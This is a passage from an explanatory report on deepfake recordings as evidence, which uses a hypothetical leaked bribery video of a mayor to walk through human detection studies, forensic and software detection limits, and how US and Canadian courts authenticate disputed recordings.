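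How a fake is made also affects how often viewers detect it. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 untrained viewers to judge 18 real clips and 18 artificial ones. Viewers caught 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those it had made from a written description. They recognised 64% of the real footage, and often mistook nature scenes for AI. Someone forging a video of a little-known mayor would probably start from photographs of him, the method that viewers in this study caught more often. But each method supplied only six clips, so one clumsy fake could have changed the percentages a good deal.

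One viewer's opinion is therefore weak evidence. Suppose 10% of leaked recordings are fake and people judge them as well as they judged the *DF26* clips. The chance that the mayor video is fake then rises from 10% to about 20% if a viewer calls it fake, and falls to about 6% if she calls it real. Asking a thousand viewers would help less than it seems, because a fake that fools one of them will probably fool many others for the same reason.

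The mayor video has sound, which might help. In older experiments by Groh and colleagues, people correctly judged 64% of silent clips of Trump and Biden, and 86% of clips with sound. Cloned voices have improved since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speakers in 80% of cases. It adds that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than fakes in text or audio alone.

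### Judges, lawyers and confidence

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University tested whether people who weigh evidence for a living do better. For *The Authentication Illusion*, whose abstract Legal Theory Blog (2026) posted in November, they asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated.

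Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio, where they tended to accept fakes, and below chance on video and text, where they tended to dismiss genuine items as fabricated. Legal training gave no advantage.

The result for video would help a guilty mayor, but it conflicts with the other studies, in which most viewers recognised most real footage. The choice of items may explain the difference. Twenty-eight items across four media is an average of seven each, so a few real videos that look odd could push a score below 50%. The conclusion that lawyers and judges do no better than anyone else is safer than the conclusion that people generally misjudge video.

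The authority to declare a recording real often goes to whoever sounds surest, but Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found that confidence was a poor sign of accuracy. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. They became less confident after taking the test, but the drop was only weakly related to how well each person had done.

For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half of the videos were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants got 62.5% right. They had predicted beforehand that they would get 62% right, and their average certainty about each answer was 64%.

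However, a group can look perfectly calibrated on average even if half its members are overconfident by 20 points and the other half are underconfident by the same amount. Individual scores varied widely, from 22% to 100%. Participants also ranked themselves about 13 places too high, on average, among a hypothetical 100 Americans. Overconfident participants were more likely to call videos human-made and more willing to share them. Those who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident, so an editor's claim that she can spot fakes is weak evidence that she can.

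### What a forensic examiner checks

A forensic examiner looks for traces that a viewer can't see or wouldn't think to measure. Some are in the file, others are in the scene, and the strongest are on the device that made the recording.

| Check | What the examiner looks for | In a compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| File structure | The order and type of data blocks, which differ between phones and editing programs | Mostly lost, because the platform writes a new file |
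| Metadata | Time, place, device and software | Usually lost |
| Sensor noise | A faint fixed pattern that links a video to one camera | Weak, and often unusable |
| Compression traces | Parts of the picture that someone has saved more times than the rest | Largely hidden by the newest compression |
| Light and geometry | Shadows, reflections and perspective that fit one scene | Mostly intact, if the details are large enough |
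| Sound | Echo and background noise that match the room, with no sudden breaks | Partly intact, though quiet sounds may go |
| Movement | Habits of speech and gesture that match known footage of the person | Partly intact |
| Source device | The original file, other recordings and logs | Unaffected, if the examiner gets the device |

Sensor noise is the most distinctive of the traces in the picture itself. Each sensor has its own fixed noise pattern because some of its light detectors respond slightly more strongly than others. To find the pattern, an examiner films a plain surface with the phone, subtracts a smoothed version of each frame to leave only the noise, and averages many frames so that the random noise cancels out and the fixed pattern remains. She then measures how closely this pattern matches the noise in the disputed video. A match shows which camera made the recording but not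 whether the scene was real.

An examiner can check light and geometry without a phone. In a photo with one light source, she draws a line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it. She repeats this for other shadows, and all the lines should meet where the light appears in the picture. A generator that has learned what shadows look like, but doesn't calculate them, can get this wrong in ways that a viewer misses. Farid used this general kind of check on the shadows in the White House video.

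An examiner working from the newspaper's copy of the mayor video could check little more than the scene, the voice and the mayor's mannerisms. A mistake in any of these, such as a shadow that points the wrong way, is good evidence of a fake. Finding no mistakes is only weak evidence that the recording is real, because a careful forger or a better generator will also avoid them.

AI sharpening can make a poor copy worse by adding false details. In an interview with the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026), Farid said that some investigators now use it on grainy faces and number plates. If the newspaper sharpened the mayor's face this way before publishing the clip, he could truthfully say that AI had altered the video.

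### What an expert can say, and how surely

Maura Grossman, who has drafted proposals for evidence reform with the judge Paul Grimm, told Thomson Reuters that even human experts can offer only probabilities, not a definite finding of authenticity. The German report on the Slovenian recordings also gave a probability.

An examiner can properly say how much more likely her findings would be if the recording were real than if it were fake. Suppose the ratio is ten to one. An editor who already thought the mayor video had a 60% chance of being real should now put it at 94%, and can publish. Someone who accepts the same evidence but began at 10%, perhaps because the source had sent forgeries before, should only reach 53%. The examiner can't say whether the video is real without deciding how likely that was before she looked at it, and she may know less about that than the editor does.

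Experts disagree about how often they can reach a useful finding. Farid told Nixon Peabody in August 2026 that with a little time his team "can almost always get to the bottom of it", using tests of geometry, physics, statistics and biometrics. Two months earlier, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported that the rise of deepfakes had made him doubt himself. Both can be true if the tools still work where his eyes no longer do, but it's hard to tell. He is a co-founder and the chief science officer of GetReal Security, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

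An examiner's own estimate of his success rate is weak evidence. In most disputes nobody ever learns the truth, so the forgeries he missed aren't counted as mistakes. Blind tests, in which examiners receive recordings whose origin only the organisers know, would be more convincing, particularly if the organisers compressed the files first.

Some of the earlier optimism came from experts too. According to e-Discovery Team's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, the reporter for the federal rulemakers relied on an assurance from Grant Fredericks, the president of Forensic Video Solutions, that advanced tools could expose fake videos and that anyone offering one would be unable to answer basic questions about who made it, when and with what technology. *The Problem of Deepfakes* is sceptical because the company's website showed no sign of new detection technology. The second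 part of the assurance fails in the mayor's case, where the newspaper can't answer those questions about a genuine video because its source is anonymous.

### Rapid-response panels

Few newsrooms employ a forensic specialist, and a reporter with a leaked video may have only a few hours to check it. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force for such cases. A journalist or fact-checker sends in the clip and any information about its source, and coordinators pass it to specialists who examine it with their own methods. The journalist then receives their assessments, which may be inconclusive, and decides what to publish.

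Such a panel gives a small newspaper the kind of help a national broadcaster could buy. Several specialists are also less likely than one to miss something, although they must all work from the same poor copy. A panel usually can't seize a phone or order anyone to hand over an original. The police may be able to, but their forensic report can come after the vote, as it did in Slovenia.

Forensic examination is also too slow to use across a whole platform. Farid said that his team can help a court, or a news outlet willing to wait a few hours, but that nobody will ever screen every upload this way. According to *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, from the National Center for State Courts, courts could become extremely slow if every disputed voicemail or screenshot needed a forensic investigation, and people who can't afford an expert would be at a disadvantage.

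### Detection software

Software is cheap and fast enough to check everything, but it works best when the generator marks its output. Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to the images and videos its Gemini software makes, and Adobe and Meta have their own versions. Finding such a mark is strong evidence that the company's software produced or processed the file. But Farid pointed out that people with bad intentions avoid these tools, and that nobody can force open-source generators to add a mark. The newspaper should check its own copy rather than one sent round by the mayor's friends, who could add a watermark to the real video by running it through an AI editor.

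Without a watermark, a detector has to recognise the statistical patterns a generator leaves, and it may not have been trained on output from the generator that made the clip. Shykula and colleagues ran nine published detectors on the *DF26* clips. All nine had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so a score of 50% is the same as guessing.

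The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking heads, but between 44% and 70% on *DF26*. One fell from 94.3% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. For two of the detectors, the researchers also separated the results for open-source and commercial generators, and both did much worse on the commercial ones. One of them scored 34.5%, so it usually rated the fakes as more authentic than the real clips. The test itself may explain part of the gap, because the commercial systems worked only from written prompts and, because of the platform's restrictions, generated no official statements.

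This test was hard for programs trained on old face swaps, and a company that retrains its detector every month would probably do better. But a forger can use a generator released since the last retraining. The National Center for State Courts says that detectors tend to do well on clean test data, do far worse on real-world fakes and need recalibrating when new generators appear. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the test and a list of the generators it covered.

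Compression also makes detection harder because it discards the fine detail in which many detectors look for traces. Shykula and colleagues cite Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test that used fakes from social media and found that the usual academic collections no longer represent what circulates there. They add that when a detector fails on such material, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the new generator, the compression or the content of the scene.

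### What a detector's flag is worth

Even a detector that works as advertised can be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose it is right 90% of the time about both real and fake items, and 2% of items are fake. Of 1,000 items, 20 are fake, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 real items. Of the 116 items it flags, 18 are fake, or about 16%.

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. For comparison, the last column below uses the best of the nine detectors on the *DF26* clips. It correctly classified about 64% of real clips and 64% of fake ones when the researchers set it to have the same error rate on both.

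| Share of items that are fake | Chance that a flagged item is fake, 90% detector | Chance that a flagged item is fake, 64% detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 4% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 50% | 90% | 64% |

The last row is plausible. Farid estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). But that figure is about viral content, and "fake" may include more than deepfakes. For the mayor video, the relevant figure is the share of fakes among anonymous leaks to newspapers, which nobody knows.

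A guilty mayor can run the genuine video through one detector after another until one calls it fake, then publish only that result. If each detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos and their errors are unrelated, ten detectors give him a 65% chance of at least one flag. Real detectors tend to make similar mistakes, so his true chance is lower, but it is still well above 10%. He could then truthfully tell reporters that a program with 90% accuracy had found his video to be AI-generated. Reporters should ask how many programs he tried. Better still, a newspaper could name the detector it will use and publish its error rates on compressed files before anyone runs the clip through it.

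### The panel of 15 October 2026

The case against detection reached the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the American federal rules of evidence, in the autumn of 2026. In May, the committee had put off the problem of deepfakes to its next meeting (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026). That meeting opened in Boston on 15 October with a panel of experts (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026).

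Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she doesn't believe a scientific method for detecting them will exist. She added that each company has its own watermarks, so there is no universal way to verify content, and that such systems will improve but never be completely reliable. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that people can't tell media made by recent models from authentic material, and that such media now takes little time or money to make.

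Norder's claim is close to what the experiments found, at least for short silent clips. Anderson's is a forecast, which is harder to assess. No experiment shows that detection will always fail, though the collapse of the nine detectors is a reason to doubt that any one method will last. Both companies sell the generators, so admitting that nobody can spot the results goes partly against their own interest. The companies also help run C2PA, and both speakers have worked on labelling AI media. If courts decided that detection was hopeless, the labels would become more important.

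Hany Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University and James Horan of NIST, the US standards agency, also sat on the panel. Press coverage focused on the companies' warning, as in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). Farid had been more hopeful about expert examination in the August interview. Subrahmanian was the corresponding author of *Deepfakes in Court* (2024), which stated that there was then "no foolproof way" to classify text, audio, video or images as authentic or AI-generated. That is a weaker claim than Anderson's, because a method can be useful without being foolproof.

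### Is provenance all that is left?

Brinsa's conclusion from the warning, that if a file can't prove itself "its history will have to", goes further than the evidence, which shows that viewers fail at judging compressed pixels by eye. An examiner who has the phone can check other things, and most of them would remain useful however much generators improved.

Provenance can't settle the mayor's case either, because the newspaper's copy arrived without any. Anderson herself didn't say that watermarks would fill the gap. Brinsa lists eight facts that Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has suggested might support a claim of fabrication, and observes that at most two concern what anyone can see or hear. At least three of the eight are true of the genuine mayor video, which has no metadata, no original file and a gap in its history. If the video's history were the only evidence, the mayor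 would have the stronger case.

Evidence can also come from outside the file. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device or established the file's digital history, but she recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the decision to let the jury see it.

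The court only had to find enough evidence for a jury to consider, so its ruling doesn't prove that the video was genuine. Someone with photographs of the room and the tattoo could have put both into a fake. Recognition is strongest when the recording contains something a forger was unlikely to know. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools to deal with deepfakes, and she still thinks so, according to Starling Lab (2026).

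The newspaper can apply the same reasoning without a court. Suppose the mayor in the video asks for $40,000 to be paid to his brother-in-law's firm by the end of March. If bank records later show that payment, the video is much more likely to be real, however good AI video generators have become. A forger who worked in the mayor's office might have known about the payment and made a fake video to match it. But the mayor would still have to explain the payment, which is harder than claiming that the video was made with AI.

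## How courts authenticate recordings now

A court can order someone to hand over the phone that made a recording, while a newspaper or forensic examiner can only ask for it. A court can also question witnesses under oath and bind both sides to its decision. But an American judge who admits a recording decides only that a jury may consider it, not that it is genuine.

### What the judge and the jury each decide

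Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording must provide enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims it is. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find this more likely than not. The Supreme Court explained in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988) that a judge applying this kind of test does not weigh the witnesses' credibility or decide whether the fact is true. If a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, the jurors see or hear it, listen to what both sides say about it and decide whether to believe it.

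The low standard comes from Rule 104(b), which applies when an item matters only if some other fact is true. A video of a mayor agreeing to a bribe matters in a bribery trial only if it really shows him, so that question goes to the jury. Rule 104(a) leaves most other preliminary questions to the judge, such as whether an expert's method is reliable. The judge must find that the method is more likely than not reliable, which is called the preponderance standard. The rule's text does not mention this standard, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has been considering whether it should.

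Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence about the mayor video and thinks there is a 40% chance that it is genuine. A witness has testified that he recognises the mayor's office and voice, and a reasonable jury could believe him even though the judge doesn't. Under Rule 901(a) she must let the jury see the video. If Rule 104(a) governed the question, she would have to exclude it.

| Question | Who decides | Test |
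|---|---|---|
| May the jury see the video? | The judge | Could a reasonable jury find it genuine? (Rules 901(a) and 104(b)) |
| May an expert testify about it? | The judge | Is the expert's method more likely than not reliable? (Rules 702 and 104(a)) |
| Should the jury see evidence that might mislead it? | The judge | Does the risk of confusion or unfair prejudice substantially outweigh the evidence's value? (Rule 403) |
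| Is the video genuine? | The jury | Do the jurors believe it after hearing both sides? |

When there is no jury, the judge answers all four questions.

The low standard stops a judge from taking a case away from the jury because she disbelieves a witness. It also admits any forgery good enough to fool one honest witness. A higher standard would keep out more forgeries but also exclude genuine recordings whose makers are dead, anonymous or afraid to testify. The paper that Legal Theory Blog posted in November argues that the present arrangement assumes, without saying so, that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least notice when they can't. Legal training gave no advantage in the paper's experiment, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

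### Witnesses, details, systems and certificates

Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of evidence that meets the standard. The proponent may combine them or use something else.

The simplest way to authenticate a recording is to call a witness who was there. An *Appellant Reply Brief* (2025) in an Iowa appeal cites *State v. Deering* (1980), in which the state's Supreme Court held that someone who saw an event can authenticate a film of it by testifying that the film accurately portrays what happened. The witness doesn't need to have held the camera or know how it works. This is strong evidence if the witness is honest, because a forger can't control what the witness remembers.

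A witness who was not present when a recording was made can still help authenticate it by identifying the speaker's voice. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia about a settlement agreement, the defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Capra, the committee's reporter, objected that deepfakes can fool people who know the speaker's voice.

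Capra's objection is sound, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a witness who knows the mayor's voice recognises it in 95% of genuine recordings, but also in 80% of good clones. If the recording had a 60% chance of being genuine before she testified, her identification of the voice raises that only to 64%. Her testimony would still satisfy Rule 901(a), because a reasonable jury could believe her.

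A recording's distinctive characteristics, including its appearance and contents, can also authenticate it when considered together with the circumstances. In *State v. Amyda*, the victim had slept through the recorded events, so the defendant argued that the prosecution needed someone who had seen them or could explain how the video was made. Brown reports that the Iowa Supreme Court disagreed on 9 October 2026, holding that the details the victim recognised were enough to authenticate the video. Iowa's rule uses the same test as the federal rule.

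Some recordings have no human witness, such as footage from a security camera in an empty corridor. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party offering the recording describe the system that made it and show that the system produces accurate results. A building manager might explain that the camera runs all night, sets its clock automatically and saves to a locked server. Her testimony gives the jury a reason to trust the camera even though she did not see what happened in the corridor.

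Parties seldom seem to rely on this method. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found only 19 written federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that dealt with it. The proponent had used it in only two of them, and 13 of the 19 also discussed a witness with knowledge. The count excludes oral rulings.

The essay also describes a problem with the rule's wording, which requires the proponent to show an accurate result. Some courts have therefore treated the rule as a test of reliability, which is a higher bar than authenticity. A federal court in Mississippi, for example, rejected the certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they did not address the system's accuracy. A camera's record may therefore be harder to authenticate than a voice that a friend says he recognises, although the friend may be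 easier to fool.

Since 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace a live witness for some electronic evidence:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers records that an electronic system generates. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, shows that the copy matches the original.

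The proponent must give the other side written notice and let it inspect the record and the certificate, so it has a fair chance to challenge them. The certificate replaces the witness but doesn't settle whether the contents are true. If an examiner copied the video from the employee's phone, a certificate under Rule 902(14) would show that the court had the same file as the phone, but not whether she had filmed a meeting or a screen.

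Content Credentials might one day support a certificate under Rule 902(13), in which an engineer from the camera's maker would attest to how the camera signs its pictures. The opposing party would then ask about cases like Nikon's, in which the signing system worked but the picture was false.

### What happens to an unsupported claim of fakery

Amyda's lawyer also relied on the best-evidence rule, which normally allows a copy in place of an original unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. The lawyer had no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video, and the Iowa Supreme Court held that speculation did not raise such a question. A defendant needs some evidence about the particular recording.

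Maryland's highest court held in *Mooney v. State* (2024) that a party offering a recording need not rule out every possibility that it is inauthentic. A Colorado appeals court reasoned in 2019 that the constant possibility of forgery doesn't justify strict authentication rules when nobody has a plausible claim of alteration.

The denial in *Huang v. Tesla* was even vaguer. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in California. His family sued, and their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements he had made on the system's safety. Tesla replied in 2023 that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of deepfakes. It did not produce evidence that the statements were fake. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument deeply troubling because it would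 let any famous person avoid responsibility for public statements. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours.

Pennypacker was deciding whether a witness had to testify, not whether a recording was authentic, and the case settled in 2024 before trial. Her order is still useful because it called for questioning the one person who knew whether he had made the statements, rather than relying on a suggestion by lawyers. Musk could have denied making them, but only under oath.

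Judges can also stop lawyers from encouraging a jury to doubt evidence without good reason. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show jurors how easily someone could fake a text message. The trial judge excluded the demonstration under Rule 403, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision because the defence had made no effort to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but a federal court in New York overturned the judgment.

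*Peterson* limits what evidence a party can show, and *Lee* limits what a lawyer can argue. These limits make it riskier to falsely call a recording fake in court than on television, since a lawyer who tries it may lose a case she had already won. But judges do not always use these powers. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Amyda did argue at trial, without support, that the video was fake, and an intermediate appeals court treated the question as one of weight for the jury. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a federal judge in California refused to let a defendant inspect the original wiretap equipment but said he could argue to the jury that the recordings were fabricated.

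Even a weak claim that a recording was faked can take a lot of work to reject. The plaintiff in *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026) said that a casino and the Las Vegas police had altered footage of a scuffle to include words he never spoke. His evidence was a brief jolt in the casino's video. The police submitted a statement from a systems administrator, the casino's owner paid for a forensic report, and the judge watched the footage himself before rejecting the claim.

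New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, by contrast, held four to three in *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026), a family court case, that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority noted that one person who had had custody of the videos had technical skills. It gave little weight to the match between the furniture in the videos and the home, because forgers often start from real pictures.

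In dissent, Judge Singas asked what expert testimony the court would now require whenever someone "cries 'deepfake'". Judge Troutman warned that a party might only have to suggest that a video was fake, leaving the other side to disprove the claim. New York courts follow their own case law instead of the federal rules, so the decision does not bind federal judges or other states.

The New York majority was right that matching furniture is weak evidence against a forger who has photographs of the room. But its conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Amyda*, where the victim also recognised a room, although the Iowa identification was stronger because she recognised her body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand as well. The courts differ mainly over which error they fear more. The New York majority wanted to keep out a possible forgery, while the Iowa court wanted to prevent a defendant from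 excluding a genuine recording just by mentioning AI.

The approach in *Amyda* can also hurt innocent defendants. A defendant framed with a forged recording may have no evidence of how it was made, and his first honest response will sound like speculation. He needs an alibi, an expert or the source footage, and each may take time and money to find.

### When the recording is the forgery

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, is the clearest known case of a party offering deepfakes as evidence. The plaintiffs submitted two videos that appeared to show a real witness. In 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a genuine video of the same person and found that the speech was flat, the mouth movements did not match the words and the pauses were in the wrong places. According to its metadata, one video came from an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account required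 features introduced with the iPhone 15.

Kolakowski responded to the forgery by dismissing the whole lawsuit, a serious penalty that may deter other forgers. But Capra called these some of the worst deepfakes ever, and a judge who can spot a robotic fake by eye may well miss a more convincing one. Kolakowski admitted that the court lacked the time, money and technical knowledge to investigate other exhibits she suspected.

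A forgery can also cause harm before any judge applies Rule 901. An informant in Texas gave the US government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details emerged only at the sentencing hearing in January 2026. How the informant made the material is unknown, so it may not have been a deepfake.

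The rules of evidence would not have stopped that indictment. Except for the rules on privilege, they do not apply to grand juries, which decide whether to charge people with serious federal crimes, or to search warrants, arrest warrants or bail decisions. An innocent mayor could therefore lose his job and his liberty over a forged video that no judge had examined for authenticity.

Emergency hearings carry a similar risk, because the accused person may not be there. In an NBC News interview that the committee reproduced, Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana imagined his wife cloning his voice to make a threatening message and taking it to a courthouse. He said a judge would sign a restraining order "every single time".

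### What the survey of federal judges counted

In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked federal trial and bankruptcy judges whether anyone in their cases had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Of the 931 who responded (45% of those asked), 15, or about 2%, said yes. Ten of them had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

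Nine of the 13 trial judges in the group had encountered deepfake claims only in civil cases, so the typical person making such a claim in federal court may be a civil litigant rather than a criminal defendant.

The Center could trace only four of the cases the judges mentioned. In one, the court never ruled on the merits of the challenge because the supporting expert report came too late. Another concerned an enlarged clip from a video the jury had already seen, not an alleged deepfake. The third was the Texas informant's case, and the public file in the fourth showed no dispute about evidence. The survey is therefore better evidence that such challenges are rare than of how judges decide them.

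The judges disagreed about whether a challenger must make some initial showing before they investigate further. Of those who had dealt with a challenge, or could not remember whether they had, eight required one and nine did not. Of the judges who had never met a challenge and answered the question, 82% said they would require one. Most of them wanted some evidence, such as a sworn statement, or at least a reason for suspicion beyond speculation. One judge with experience gave the good example of a picture that placed a man somewhere he had never been.

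Among judges who had never handled a challenge, 55% wanted new rules on deepfakes, compared with five of the 15 who had handled one. Fifteen judges are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The survey could not count forgeries that fooled everybody, because nobody challenged them and the judge had nothing to report. It would also miss defendants who pleaded guilty and parties who settled because of a fake recording. The Center asked only federal judges, whereas state courts handle nearly all family disputes and most criminal prosecutions. More than half the judges did not answer. The figures also combine honest challenges with false ones, so they don't show how many deepfakes reached federal courts or how many people lied about real recordings.

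### Canada's guidance for judges

Canadian judges have recently received more detailed advice than American federal judges get from their rules. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published guidance on digital media evidence on 20 October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance includes checklists for evidence that a party admits was made with AI, evidence that a party presents as genuine although AI made or altered it, and documents prepared with AI's help.

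The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance doesn't change the law. The Council warns judges about both fabricated evidence and what it calls the deepfake defence, according to the defence lawyer Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. Judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, or dismiss it out of hand, but should look at the rest of the evidence.

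The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* notes that in *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario case, Justice Brock Jones took judicial notice of the spread of deepfakes, accepting it as fact without requiring proof. He still rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. In *R. v. Cheng* (2025), also in Ontario, the court accepted that people can manipulate electronic records and concluded that it had to consider carefully how much weight to give the exhibits.

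Canadian and American courts thus agree that "it could be fake" isn't enough. The Canadian approach is more explicit about what happens after a recording is admitted. The Council advises judges to treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions, so a recording can be authenticated and still count for little. It also distinguishes a challenge to the file from a challenge to the events it shows. Storage logs can prove that nobody changed a file after it was saved without proving that the scene was real.

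The Council also suggests that judges ask who takes responsibility for a recording. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" can show that she has a file but cannot vouch for its contents. The judge may still admit the recording, but can give it less weight and look harder at where it came from.

Lee lists some facts that an honest defendant could use to begin a challenge: unexplained edits, gaps in a file's history, a missing original and a reason for someone to fabricate the evidence. But several of these facts, like several of Capra's eight signs of fabrication, are also true of the genuine mayor video. A judge who treated them as strong evidence of forgery would let the source's caution help the guilty mayor.

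Canadian legislation is less demanding than the guidance. The Canada Evidence Act presumes that a computer system has kept an electronic record intact if the system was working properly, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The litigator Kelly Friedman argues that many deepfakes would easily pass this test (Mach, 2026, *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*). She is right that the presumption does not protect against a fake saved on a working computer. A proponent must still offer some evidence that the recording is what it purports to be, but this standard is as low as the American one.

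By late October, no Canadian civil court had published a ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on the subject, with the text due in November.

### The mayor recording in court

Suppose a federal prosecutor charges the mayor with bribery and offers the video as a genuine recording of him agreeing to steer the contract. If the employee comes forward, the prosecutor can easily authenticate the video. The employee can testify that she filmed the meeting and that the video accurately shows it, and an examiner can certify that the court's copy matches the file on her phone. The jury will see the video even if the mayor's lawyer asks whether she disliked him or stopped filming too soon.

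If the source stays anonymous, the prosecutor has only the newspaper's copy. A reporter could testify that it came from an unnamed source, which would authenticate it as a file the newspaper received. But no reasonable jury could conclude from this alone that the mayor took a bribe, so the judge should exclude it.

The prosecutor would need more evidence, such as bank records of the payment the two men discuss and testimony from a colleague who recognises the office, the mayor's voice and the watch he always wears. That would probably be enough under the reasoning in *Amyda*. A judge who followed the majority in *M.S.* might discount the office and the watch and want to hear from an expert or examine the phone.

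Now suppose the video is a deepfake. The forger copied the office from photographs and cloned the voice, and a colleague honestly testifies that he recognises both. His testimony is the same as in the genuine case, so the judge admits the forgery too under Rule 901(a). The bank records could expose it, unless the forger knew about the payment.

The mayor's denial to reporters is of little use to him in court. If he offers it as proof that the video is fake, it is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. He has to testify instead, which exposes him to cross-examination and to prosecution for perjury if he lies. Testifying raises both the chance that someone disproves his denial and the loss he suffers if they do. An innocent mayor faces the same questions but has much less to fear.

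A defendant can also refuse to testify, and the jury may not hold his silence against him. His lawyer can still point out that the prosecutor has no original file, metadata or named source. The lawyer cannot show the jury unrelated deepfakes or claim without any basis that AI made the video. But jurors will have heard of deepfakes, so they may doubt the video if she reminds them that nobody has produced the phone said to have recorded it.

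The burden of proof then helps the mayor. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so jurors who have little other evidence and think the video is 64% likely to be genuine should acquit. An acquittal would not mean that the video was fake, although the mayor would probably tell voters that it did.

When the state prosecutes someone for making a deepfake, the burden is reversed, and prosecutors must prove that the clip is false. Sandle (2026) reported in September, in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, that a jury had acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in New Hampshire's first such prosecution. The verdict doesn't establish that the clip was genuine.

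The mayor could sue the newspaper for libel. As a public official, he would have to prove that its story was false and that the newspaper knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. The newspaper's lawyers could demand his diary and phone records and question him under oath, as the Huang family's lawyers wanted to question Musk. An innocent mayor might welcome this, although he could prove the video fake and still lose if the newspaper had been careful. A guilty mayor has good reason to deny the story only to the press.

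## Proposed evidence rules for deepfake claims

An American jury can hear a forged recording if one honest witness says she recognises the voice on it, even if the judge suspects a deepfake. Since 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been working on a new provision, Rule 901(c), that would let the judge keep such a recording out. The rule is still a working draft that no court applies, and the committee has not decided whether courts need it.

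### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

The version in the May report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) leaves the ordinary standard in place for most recordings. A dispute about AI fabrication would go through four steps:

1. The opponent gives notice before trial that he will offer evidence of fabrication.
2. He presents evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. This is the same low standard that the proponent has to meet today.
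3. If he succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise she excludes it.
4. If she admits it, both sides can still argue about it before the jury.

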